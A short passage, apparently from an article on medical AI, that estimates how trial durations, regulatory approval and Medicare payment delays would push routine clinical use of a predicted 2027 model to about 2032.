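If Suleyman is right, the model he expects will appear in November 2027. If a trial of it takes 21 months from release to publication, the median for the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf's team mapped, the results will arrive in August 2029. Even if regulators approve the system immediately, ordinary use would be delayed until 2032 if Medicare takes another three years to pay for it, as it did with the mammogram software. The 2030 date in *JAMA* is more realistic for systems that researchers are already testing, or for places that follow Utah and allow a narrow use before the trials are finished.
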